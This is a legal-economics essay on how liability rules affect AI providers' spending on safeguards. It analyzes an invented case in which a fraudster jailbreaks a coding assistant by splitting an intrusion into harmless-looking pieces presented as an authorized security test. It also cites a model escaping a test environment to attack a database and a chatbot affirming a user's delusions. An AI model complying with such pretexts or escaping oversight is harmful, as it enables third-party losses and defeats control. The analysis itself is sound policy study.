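# Strict liability, reasonable care and safe harbors: how liability rules shape AI providers' investment in resisting misuse

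## What happens when a user gets round an AI model's safeguards

AI providers, the companies that develop AI models and offer them to others, put safeguards in and around their models to stop or detect harmful use. Some users get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, an input or method that makes a model give help the safeguards are meant to block. If the user then harms another person, a court or legislature has to decide whether the provider owes the victim anything. Under strict liability, the provider pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took fewer precautions than a reasonable provider would have. A safe harbor protects the provider from liability as long as it meets stated conditions, such as following a published standard. The choice of rule also affects providers' incentives. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan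 and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the prospect of court judgments and costly settlements can push AI companies toward safer practices.

In an invented case, a clinic keeps its billing records on a server it has not updated for a year. A fraudster opens an account with a small software firm that sells a coding assistant. The firm did not build the model behind the assistant. It pays for access to the model, which a provider runs on its own machines. The fraudster asks for help breaking into the clinic's network, and the model refuses. He then splits the job into harmless-looking pieces and describes them as a security test the clinic has authorized, and the model complies. With its help, he finds an unpatched flaw in the server, copies the billing records, sends patients convincing false invoices and diverts some of the clinic's income. The patients lose $600,000. The clinic loses $400,000,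 partly in diverted payments and partly in the cost of rebuilding its systems. Nobody finds the fraudster.

### Where the provider could have acted

The model in this case is hosted. Users send it requests through a website or a programming interface, and its parameters stay with the provider. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, stresses how much control this leaves the provider after release. The provider can monitor how people use the model, change its behavior and cut off any customer, including a business such as the software firm.

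The provider's first chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when it can test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, and restrict who gets it. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use that June, it had a weaker model answer queries on some sensitive topics.

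The provider could screen the fraudster's prompts and the model's replies for signs of a jailbreak as each request came in. It could also check identities and watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time. OpenAI, for example, lets users verify their identity to do higher-risk cybersecurity work with its models. Account monitoring matters a good deal here because each of the fraudster's requests looked innocent and only the sequence revealed the fraud. But the software firm held his name and payment details, so the provider saw the sequence without knowing who was behind it. After a report from the clinic or a security researcher, the provider could still close the account, repair the weakness before others used it, and give its logs to investigators.

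The fraudster got past the refusal training, the filters and the monitoring. That alone does not show that the provider was careless. UK government testers have found a way through every system they have examined, and tighter filters also block legitimate requests (over-refusal).

Most of these opportunities disappear with an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. Anyone with a little technical skill can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or correct the copies.

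### Who could pay

The fraudster owes the whole million dollars, but he is the person least likely to pay it. Victims usually cannot find someone like him, and if they do, he is often judgment-proof, meaning he has too few assets to cover the damages. The police may not find him either. When the FBI warned in December 2026 about hackers using AI, it announced no arrests or charges and identified nobody responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

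The software firm is easy to find, and it chose to accept the fraudster as a customer. But a small firm may not have a million dollars, and it had little control over how the model responds to a jailbreak. The patients might also sue the clinic for running an outdated server, making the clinic both victim and defendant. Cloud companies, chip makers and developers of hacking tools also contributed, but less directly.

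That leaves the provider, which is identifiable, probably solvent, and in control of the model. Control is a better reason to make it pay than solvency, which is a poor reason on its own. Only the provider could have acted at all four points, and once it fixes a weakness, no user can exploit that weakness, whichever business gives them access to the model.

### What the victims must prove

Tort law lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them. In a negligence suit against the provider, the patients and the clinic would have to prove duty, breach, cause in fact, proximate cause and damages.

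Duty means that the defendant had a legal obligation to be careful toward the plaintiff. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, including strangers with whom they have no contract. The clinic's patients would have difficulty establishing a duty because they lost only money. As Ramakrishnan notes, negligence law imposes a duty to guard against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, which could complicate recovery even where a hacker empties a victim's bank account. A patient injured because the intrusion disabled a machine would find it much easier to establish a duty. The clinic's position may fall between these two if a court treats the harm to its systems as property damage. Judges also use the duty requirement to keep whole categories of claims from reaching juries. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers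 need not check whether their customers hold valid licenses.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. A court would compare the provider's safeguards with those of a reasonable provider, and would give weight to any safety statute the provider broke and to industry custom.

To establish cause in fact, a victim must normally show that the loss would not have happened without the provider's breach. The provider can reply that the fraudster would have switched to another model. The victim may also face an earlier obstacle, never learning that the thief used AI, let alone which system. Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate this with a stolen bank login.

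Proximate cause limits liability to harms connected closely enough to the breach, which usually means foreseeable ones. A criminal's decision to commit a crime can count as an "intervening cause" that frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability. Courts now tend to accept this defense only when the crime was unforeseeable, and AI companies have weakened it by publicly acknowledging the risk of serious misuse. However, courts apply foreseeability flexibly and have sometimes shielded manufacturers, including gun makers, from suits over easily predictable misuse.

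Damages cover the compensable loss, which here is up to $600,000 for the patients and $400,000 for the clinic. A court may add punitive damages for especially reckless conduct.

### How the case ends under each rule

Suppose the victims establish duty and causation. Under strict liability, they win the million dollars even if the provider had the best safeguards in the industry. Under negligence, the provider pays nothing if it monitored accounts as well as a reasonable provider would, but it probably pays if it had received three reports of the same jailbreak and hadn't fixed it.

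Product liability covers companies that make and sell defective products. The victims would allege a design defect, arguing that the model's weak safeguards made it unreasonably dangerous. The result would vary by state, because product liability mixes strict rules with others that closely resemble negligence. One important version is based on the safety that consumers legitimately expect, which is hard to apply to patients who never used the model. Ramakrishnan lists this special concern for consumers as a drawback of using product liability to govern AI. A court would also have to accept that a hosted model is a product.

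Under a safe harbor, the court would decide whether the provider met the statute's conditions, not how good its safeguards were. Suppose the conditions are prescribed tests before release and prompt reports of incidents. A provider that met them would owe nothing, even if a cheap further precaution would have stopped the fraudster, while a provider that missed one would lose the protection and face the ordinary rules. Immunity goes further, because it does not depend on how careful the defendant was. Even a provider that failed to act on three reports of the jailbreak would win, and the judge could dismiss the suit near its beginning. The best-known American example of immunity is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

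### Misuse and a model's own misconduct

The clinic's loss began with misuse, meaning a person's use of a model to cause wrongful harm. A model can produce the same loss without anyone intending harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells an AI system to make money, and the system hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Both kinds of event have happened. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 news report of a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data, and an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's database on its own. When a model misbehaves by itself, the dispute is about why it did so and whether the developer should have prevented it. The subject here is misuse, where the question is how far one party must go to stop another party's crime.

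Who was hurt also matters. Many of the early American lawsuits over chatbots concern harm to the user, such as suits by families who allege that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide. The clinic's patients are third parties, who never agreed to the provider's terms of service, got no benefit from the model and had no chance to protect themselves from it. A model's own misconduct can also harm third parties. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges roughly that a chatbot confirmed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. A user can also be hurt by his own jailbreak, but his claim is much weaker than the patients' because he defeated the protection himself.

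### The warnings of late 2026

Security agencies reported a surge of AI-assisted intrusions in the autumn of 2026. On November 3 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later three NCSC specialists published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). They had seen the increase since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They linked it to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which an AI model plans and carries out the steps of an intrusion to reach a goal the attacker sets.

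The FBI concentrated at first on one such program, ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defenses. In the text of its November alert, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, the bureau lists healthcare among the industries that attackers had targeted with ARTEX since August. It adds that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, and that thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on December 5, extends the warning to AI-driven attacks in general. ("Super intelligence" is the term for AI that a Trump administration executive order prescribes.)

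These warnings are better evidence that the attacks are happening than of how many there are. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no count in December. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported "numerous" incidents without separating attempts from successful break-ins. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

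Details in the warnings also complicate the case against a provider. The NCSC cites "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as part of the reason attacks have become so cheap. No provider monitors an attacker who runs an open model, and one who buys resold access uses a hosted model under somebody else's account. The warnings do not show how often attackers jailbroke a hosted model, so nobody can estimate from them how much of the harm better safeguards would have prevented. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of what it saw. A provider in the clinic case would quote that finding when arguing about the outdated server. The victims would quote the FBI on attackers with minimal expertise, because their strongest evidence on cause in fact would be that the fraudster could not have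 broken in alone.

### The default in the United States

Unless a legislature passes a law on the matter, ordinary state tort law decides the clinic's case. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability covers certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and courts rarely add new ones.

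There is very little case law on misuse. Most tort claims settle, and the rest can take years to reach judgment. The prominent suits so far mostly involve vulnerable users rather than fraudsters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit over a teenager's death, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle it along with four related cases. California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but this would not help the clinic, because the provider in that case would blame a person.

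Commentators disagree widely about what the courts should do. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models, which would leave the patients with a claim against the small software firm but not the model's developer. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should bear no liability for enabling misuse indefensible, though he thinks courts may often need to limit the duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to diverge, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. The patients' claim might therefore reach a jury in one state and be dismissed in another.

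## Calculating what each liability rule rewards

A provider decides how much to spend on safeguards long before anyone like the clinic's patients sues it, so its decision depends on the compensation it expects to pay over many such cases. In economists' models, the provider chooses the level of safeguards that minimizes the total of safeguard costs and expected compensation. Society's total is the cost of the safeguards plus all the harm they fail to prevent, whether or not anyone pays for it. A liability rule gives the right incentive when the same level of safeguards minimizes both totals.

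A hypothetical provider can choose among three levels of safeguards. None means it releases its model without any. Basic consists of refusal training and filters that check each request. Full adds identity checks and account monitoring, which might have caught the fraudster in the clinic case. The amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total for society |
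|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Full | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Full is best for society, because moving from Basic to Full costs $15 million and prevents $25 million of harm. Some misuse remains, but trying to remove it could cost more than the harm it prevents. If a stricter system cost another $20 million and cut the harm to $5 million, the total would rise to $50 million.

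If the law never makes the provider pay, its total is just the cost of its safeguards, and None is cheapest. Real providers do spend money on safety without a court order, partly because their business customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling access to several competing firms. The firms lose money when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety even though it bears none of the accident costs. It may still invest too little, because it collects only part of what its investment is worth to the firms. The market protects strangers less than it protects the firms, because strangers' losses count only if they damage a firm's reputation or bring it a penalty.

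Under strict liability, if the provider pays for every harm, its total cost is the same as society's (100, 50 or 40). It chooses Full because that total is the lowest, and no court has to decide which safeguards were good enough.

### Shavell's comparison of the two rules

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) provides the standard model. One version fits the clinic's patients, because its victims are strangers who buy nothing from the seller. For each unit sold, a seller that takes care x spends c(x) and causes expected harm l(x). More care raises the cost and lowers the harm, though each further step lowers it by less. The socially best level of care minimizes c(x) + l(x). A strictly liable seller pays for both the care and the harm, so it minimizes the same sum.

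Under negligence, the result depends on the due-care level, the amount of precaution a court treats as enough. If the court sets it at Full, the provider can spend $25 million and owe nothing, or choose Basic and pay 10 + 40 = $50 million, so it again chooses Full. The victims now bear the $15 million of harm that Full does not prevent, which the provider would bear under strict liability.

Because of that difference, a careful provider's prices under negligence leave out the remaining harm, so customers buy more than they would if they faced the whole cost. Shavell therefore ranks strict liability above negligence, and negligence above no liability. The ranking is open to dispute where a product also benefits people who do not pay for it, as Ramakrishnan argues in defending negligence for AI.

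Shavell assumes that injurers pay for all the harm the rule assigns to them, that courts judge care without error and that the legal system costs nothing to run. He also assumes competitive sellers, as Tsuneki (2009) points out in *Socially Optimal Liability Rules for Firms with Natural Monopoly*. That assumption fits frontier AI poorly because a handful of companies dominate the field. The example can show what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

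### Why the provider should pay for the user's wrong

In Shavell's model the seller causes the accident, but in a misuse case the user does, so the obvious alternative is to hold the user liable. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) work out when user liability is enough. In their model, makers sell a dangerous product whose users may harm other people, by accident or on purpose. Makers can reduce the risk by building in safety features, and users can reduce it by taking care.

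Hay and Spier find that if users can pay for all the harm they do, the law should make only the users liable. Users then take care, and they will pay extra for safer products because these reduce what they may owe, so makers build them. If users cannot pay, they take too little care and buy too many cheap, dangerous products. The best strict rule then makes the user pay as much as he can and the maker pay the rest, which Hay and Spier call "residual-manufacturer liability". They add in a footnote that rich users whom the law will probably never reach create a similar problem. Nobody found the clinic's fraudster, so the provider would owe the whole million dollars whether he was rich or poor.

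The rule can backfire when users differ. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of potential buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1 percent cause $300 of harm each and value the product at $310.01. If makers are not liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If makers are liable, they must add the average harm of $3 to the price, and at $13 the harmless buyers leave. The price then has to rise to $310 to cover the harm done by the buyers who remain. For every hundred potential customers, the net benefit falls from about $296 to one cent.

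This happens only if harmful users care less about price than harmless ones and the maker cannot tell them apart. Hay and Spier observe that manufacturers usually cannot control what happens to a product after they sell it. The provider of a hosted model has some control. It can use identity checks and account monitoring to refuse or restrict suspicious users instead of raising everyone's price, so this kind of collapse seems less likely. It could still happen with users who look innocent, as the fraudster did at first.

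Hay and Spier leave open how far down the supply chain liability should go. They ask whether the companies that made the fertilizer, sold the diesel fuel and rented out the truck Timothy McVeigh used in the Oklahoma City bombing should all be liable for the 168 deaths. An older theory offers a way to choose among them. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

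Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to internet companies and set out Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

- practicable penalties cannot deter the misconduct, and the misconduct is serious;
- the gatekeeper has too little private reason to prevent it;
- the gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them;
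- legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties do not deter a fraudster who expects to escape punishment, and the market gives an AI provider little reason to protect strangers. The cost of detection depends on the kind of gatekeeping. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who watch over a client through a long relationship, and whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities. A provider acts as a bouncer when its filter rejects an openly criminal request, and as a chaperone when it monitors accounts, which is harder because the provider has to understand what very different customers are doing.

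The condition about market alternatives is the hardest for an AI provider to meet, because a user it refuses may turn to another provider or to an open-weight model. In the example, Full prevents $25 million more harm on the provider's own system than Basic does, at an extra cost of $15 million. If more than 40 percent of that harm moves to other models, Full prevents less than $15 million of additional harm to society, and Basic becomes the better choice. The provider's own total does not change, so full strict liability would still lead it to choose Full.

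Lawyers have applied similar reasoning to computer crime. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) questioned internet providers' near-immunity for their part in spreading worms and viruses. But a gatekeeper that could help should not necessarily be liable. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, together with the liability of the wrongdoers, it deters at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show.

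### Harm the provider never pays for

The totals so far assume that providers pay for all the harm they are liable for. The enforcement rate is the share of misuse harm for which victims trace a liable provider, sue it and make it pay. This rate can be low even when each step usually succeeds. Suppose victims learn that AI played a part in 70 percent of the harm, identify the model behind 80 percent of that harm, and sue and collect for 90 percent of the harm they have traced to a model. The enforcement rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.5.

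Nobody has measured the real rate, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because victims would struggle to trace the cause. Legal limits on claims also lower the rate. If a court rejected the claims of the clinic's patients because they lost only money, the provider would pay at most $400,000 of the $1 million of harm.

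At an enforcement rate of 0.5, strict liability no longer leads the provider to choose Full. The provider expects to pay for half of the remaining harm, so it chooses Basic, which costs 10 + 20 = $30 million, over Full, which costs 25 + 7.5 = $32.5 million. Under negligence with Full as the due-care level, it chooses Full because a careful provider owes nothing. Full then costs only $25 million, while Basic still costs $30 million.

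The reason is that the step from Basic to Full saves the provider different amounts under the two rules. A strictly liable provider spends $15 million more and cuts its expected payments by half of $25 million, which is not enough. Under negligence, the same step ends its liability altogether and saves half of $40 million. Writing e for the enforcement rate, the provider chooses Full over Basic when:

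- under strict liability, 25 + 15e < 10 + 40e, so e must exceed 0.6;
- under negligence, 25 < 10 + 40e, so e must exceed 0.375.

The same method gives the thresholds for other figures. Under strict liability, the threshold is the extra cost of the better safeguards divided by the harm they prevent (15/25). Under negligence, it is that extra cost divided by all the harm that remains with the weaker safeguards (15/40).

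When the rate is between 0.375 and 0.6, negligence leads the provider to the best level of safeguards and strict liability does not, which reverses Shavell's ranking of the rules. Above 0.6, both rules lead it to choose Full. Below 0.375, the provider finds it cheaper to be careless and pay when caught. Shavell notes that an injurer who chooses to be negligent is in effect strictly liable, and in the example the two rules give the same results below 0.375. The provider chooses Basic until the rate falls below about 0.17, and then None.

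The advantage of negligence also depends on assuming that a careless provider pays for all $40 million of harm under Basic, including the $15 million that would have happened under Full. Shavell's model leaves out causal limits on liability. A court that applied them strictly would make the provider pay only for the $25 million that its carelessness caused. At an enforcement rate of 0.5, Basic would then cost the provider 10 + 12.5 = $22.5 million, less than the $25 million for Full, and the threshold for negligence would rise to 0.6, the same as for strict liability.

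Courts may find it hard to separate those groups of victims. Each victim of the provider with Basic safeguards has a 62.5 percent chance (25/40) of being someone Full would have protected. If a court accepted that figure as proof that the breach more likely than not caused the loss, every victim would win, and the threshold would return to 0.375.

Courts could offset a low enforcement rate by raising damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula multiplies the harm by one over the probability of having to pay. At a rate of 0.5, double damages would restore the strictly liable provider's original incentives, with Full as its cheapest choice. Even damages of 1.2 times the harm would raise its expected liability to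 the threshold of 0.6 times the harm. But a court would have to estimate how much harm never led to a suit, and the multiplier would have to apply to careful providers too. Courts now use punitive damages for especially reckless conduct, so a provider that chose Basic after an honest calculation would not face them.

The other answer is to regulate safety directly. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: the chance that the injurer never faces suit, who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the full harm (the example assumes that the provider can), and administrative costs.

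### Proving that the provider was careless

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI's complexity can make the facts of a defendant's negligence so unclear that the plaintiff cannot meet her burden of proof. Suppose that victims who reach court can prove the breach only 70 percent of the time. At an enforcement rate of 0.5, a careless provider expects to pay for 35 percent of the harm it fails to prevent. Basic then costs it 10 + 14 = $24 million, while Full still costs $25 million, so Basic is again the less expensive choice under negligence.

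The gap is only $1 million, and a success rate a little above 75 percent would close it. Under negligence, the provider chooses Full only if the enforcement rate multiplied by the rate at which victims prove breach exceeds 0.375. If victims prove breach less than 62.5 percent of the time, negligence needs a higher enforcement rate than strict liability to get the provider to choose Full.

Strict liability avoids this problem because the court does not examine care. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, explains that a court applying strict liability needs to know only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also know what precautions cost and which ones the defendant took. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), which models the regulation of social media platforms, gives this as a reason a regulator might prefer strict liability, since outsiders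 cannot easily see how a platform's algorithms work. The paper nevertheless rejects strict liability for disinformation, because the causal link between platform and harm is loose and the size of the harm is hard to estimate. AI misuse varies in both respects. A forged invoice produces a known loss, and a victim who has the provider's logs may be able to trace it, but a false rumor written with a chatbot's help is much closer to the disinformation case.

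### A safe harbor that Basic satisfies

Now suppose that Basic safeguards are enough to qualify for a safe harbor. The provider can spend $10 million on Basic and owe nothing. Full would cost $25 million and wouldn't reduce its liability any further, and None would cost $50 million at an enforcement rate of 0.5, so the provider chooses Basic.

Under the safe harbor, the provider would choose Basic even if every victim recovered, whereas ordinary strict liability would then lead it to choose Full. The safe harbor's one good effect is that it brings in providers that would otherwise do nothing. At an enforcement rate of 0.15, strict liability and negligence both leave the provider at None, but the safe harbor makes Basic cheaper than None (10 against 15).

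If only Full meets the safe harbor's conditions, the provider's choice depends on its liability outside the safe harbor. Under strict liability with an enforcement rate of 0.5, Basic costs $30 million and Full costs $25 million, so the provider chooses Full and qualifies. Under negligence, with victims proving breach 70 percent of the time, Basic costs only $24 million, so the provider chooses Basic. The safe harbor therefore gives providers less incentive to choose Full when ordinary liability is weak.

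*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor for tort claims over user misuse and, as an alternative, a presumption in the provider's favor that victims can rebut. In the example, the presumption would have the same effect as victims proving breach less often. If victims rebutted it 30 percent of the time, Basic would cost the provider $16 million, well below the price of Full.

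### A better safeguard appears

Suppose researchers then develop a safeguard, New, that costs $30 million a year in total and leaves $2 million of harm. Society's total is $32 million with New, compared with $40 million with Full. At an enforcement rate of 0.8, the provider would face these totals.

| Rule | None | Basic | Full | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 80 | 42 | 37 | 31.6 |
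| Negligence, due care still at Full | 80 | 42 | 25 | 30 |
| Safe harbor still met by Basic, strict liability outside | 80 | 10 | 25 | 30 |

Under strict liability, the provider adds the New safeguard because it saves money by preventing harm that nobody yet expects it to prevent. Under negligence, it gains nothing from doing more than the court requires, so it stays at Full even though spending another $5 million would prevent $13 million of harm. The same happens with a safe harbor fixed at Full, and one fixed at Basic does worse.

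Courts could fix this by raising the due-care level. If a court treated New as the standard, Full would cost the provider $37 million and New $30 million, so the provider would switch to New. But the court would have to learn that the safeguard exists, what it costs and how well it works, and the provider usually knows all this first. Hay and Spier see an advantage of liability over regulation in leaving safety decisions to manufacturers, who probably know more than regulators about what changes are feasible. That argument favors strict liability most strongly where safeguards improve quickly, since a due-care level based on last year's methods may already be out of date.

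The rule also affects whether anyone develops the New safeguard. At an enforcement rate of 0.8, a strictly liable provider would save $5.4 million a year by using the safeguard, so it might pay for the research. Under negligence with the due-care level fixed at Full, the research would be worth nothing to the provider. Society would gain $8 million a year from this provider's use of the safeguard alone, and more if rivals copied the method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that firms underinvest in safety research because it has large spillovers and high upfront costs. No rule in the example rewards a provider for harm that its research prevents on a rival's system.

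### Legitimate requests that the safeguards block

The last run excludes the New safeguard and assumes that Full's tighter controls also block legitimate work. These over-refusals cost outsiders $20 million a year. For example, a hospital's security engineer might be refused help testing a flaw, which then stays open and leads to patients being harmed. Society's total cost with Full rises to 25 + 15 + 20 = $60 million, so Basic, at $50 million, is now the best choice.

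A strictly liable provider that pays for all harm from misuse still chooses Full. Its total cost is $40 million with Full and $50 million with Basic, because victims of misuse can sue it but the hospital's patients cannot sue it for refusing to help. Hamdani found this problem in liability for internet service providers. An intermediary that must pay for all its users' wrongs but does not share in all the benefits of their lawful activity will block too much.

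Hamdani's example is Yale University, which gave its students internet access. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale because students were using the file-sharing service Napster over its network, and Yale immediately blocked Napster. Yale did not bear the students' loss of the service, so the threat of liability weighed more heavily in its decision.

How badly this distorts a provider's choice depends on how much of the cost the provider bears. Hamdani contrasts universities with auction sites, which lose money when they remove a lawful listing because their fees rise with the sale price. An AI provider that charges for use falls somewhere between them. A refused customer may pay less or leave, but the provider loses only its fee, while the answer may have been worth far more to the customer or to other people. In the example, if the provider bore more than half of the $20 million as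 lost business, Full would cost it more than $50 million and it would choose Basic on its own.

Otherwise the law has to correct the incentive. Hamdani proposes keeping strict liability but reducing the damages. Cutting them below 60 percent of the harm would lead the provider to choose Basic, though he warns that reduced penalties work properly only for intermediaries that lose something each time they block. He also suggests a negligence rule. A court that counted the cost of over-refusal would set the due-care level at Basic, and the provider would meet it for $10 million and have no reason to go further. A court that ignored over-refusals would set the level at Full, with the same bad result as strict liability.

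A low enforcement rate can also give the right result by accident. At a rate of 0.5, the strictly liable provider chooses Basic, which was too little in the earlier runs but is now correct. Doubling damages to make up for the missing suits would make it choose Full again. Setting a damages multiplier therefore requires estimates of both over-refusal costs and the enforcement rate.

### What a drafter would have to measure

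The most important figure is how much harm remains at each level of safeguards. If Basic left less than $30 million of harm instead of $40 million, Full would no longer be worth its extra cost, even without over-refusals. Providers know what their safeguards cost, and they could begin to estimate the effect of a change by comparing reported incidents before and after it. But reported incidents miss harm that nobody connected to the model, and a fall in misuse on one system may only mean that users have moved elsewhere. Checking whether they have moved would require tracing the same kinds of crime across several providers and open-weight models.

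The enforcement rate is similarly hard to measure because its denominator includes harm that never led to a claim. Surveys of fraud victims and insurers' records of cyber claims could capture some of this harm. A drafter does not need an exact rate, however, because the choice of rule is difficult only near a threshold. With the original three levels and reliable proof of breach, any estimate between 0.4 and 0.55 would favor negligence. Settlements make it harder to learn how often victims prove breach, because most cases never produce a finding on care.

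To estimate the harm from over-refusal, an auditor could sample blocked requests, check how many were legitimate and find out what losses the refusals caused users. Losses to people who never used the model, such as the hospital's patients, are harder to estimate. These losses determine the result of the last run, and no provider's accounts would show them.

The example also treats the provider as the only party that can prevent harm. In the clinic case, the software firm could have checked its customer, and the clinic could have updated its server. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Shavell's work, argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Shavell similarly finds that victims have no financial reason to take care if the provider pays regardless of what they do,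 so he pairs strict liability with a defense based on the victim's own carelessness. The defense would matter for the clinic but hardly at all for its patients, who could not have updated the server.

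## Deciding whether a provider's safeguards were reasonable

Negligence gives providers the right incentive only if courts can recognize reasonable care. Courts assess specific precautions rather than choosing from ready-made levels of safeguards. The victims name a precaution that the provider left out, and the jury decides whether a reasonable provider would have taken it.

Judges and lawyers often assess whether safeguards were reasonable using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

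The formula is easy to misapply to an AI provider. A safeguard protects everyone the provider's users might harm, so P × L has to include all the harm it would prevent, not just the plaintiffs' share. A monitoring system that costs $15 million a year is worth the money if it prevents forty thefts like the $1 million one in the clinic case. B has to include the cost of over-refusal.

Juries seldom see the formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to consider only how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula matters more in expert testimony and in the judge's decision whether to send the case to a jury.

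### Naming the missing precaution

The clinic and its patients should start with the cheapest safeguard that would have stopped the fraudster. Suppose the provider had received three reports of his jailbreak, a repair would have cost $200,000, and the weakness, if left unrepaired, would lead to four thefts like the clinic's, each causing $1 million of harm, for a total of $4 million. The provider can argue that three of the four thieves would have used another model instead, but even then the repair would prevent $1 million of harm, five times its cost.

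The case is harder if nobody had reported the jailbreak. The fraudster's requests looked innocent one at a time, so the victims would have to argue that the provider should have connected them. The burden then includes the staff who review suspicious accounts and the trouble for genuine security testers, whose work looks much like what the fraudster claimed to be doing.

Identity checks can reduce that burden. OpenAI's program for high-risk cybersecurity work, which began in February 2026, also lets companies request access for whole teams and lets some researchers apply to an invitation-only tier. Most customers never need the riskiest abilities, so they avoid the inconvenience. In the clinic case, however, the software firm dealt with the customers, so the provider would have needed a contract term requiring the firm to check them. The victims could argue that omitting this term was the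 breach.

Staged release is an older precaution. Ramakrishnan traces it to 2019, when OpenAI released the smallest version of a language model and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. The delay lets defenders use a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it. But everyone else waits months for the model, and the delay helps only defenders who act. A clinic that had not updated its server for a year would probably not have used the time to do so.

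It is disputed whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, argues that a provider is not liable in negligence for a harm that no available precaution would have prevented, because courts do not question the decision to release the model. He is writing about models that misbehave on their own, but a jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop raises the same problem. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can be careless if the remaining risk is too high. He cites a British judge's remark that a club should not play cricket on a ground if it cannot do so without substantial risk to others, and a 2014 Pennsylvania decision on drug makers.

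The test in the Pennsylvania decision is hard to meet, because it concerns drugs too harmful for anyone to use. Few people would describe a general-purpose model that way. The argument is stronger against releasing one dangerous ability, such as carrying out a whole intrusion without help, than against releasing the model.

### What filters cost and how well they work

A court would also need to know what the missing precaution costs and how well it works. The most detailed public figures concern filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from two classifiers, models trained to detect harmful text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The team wrote a list of permitted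 and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate examples from the list, and trained the classifiers on them. The team can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining.

In automated tests, the model with filters refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The filters increased computing use by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

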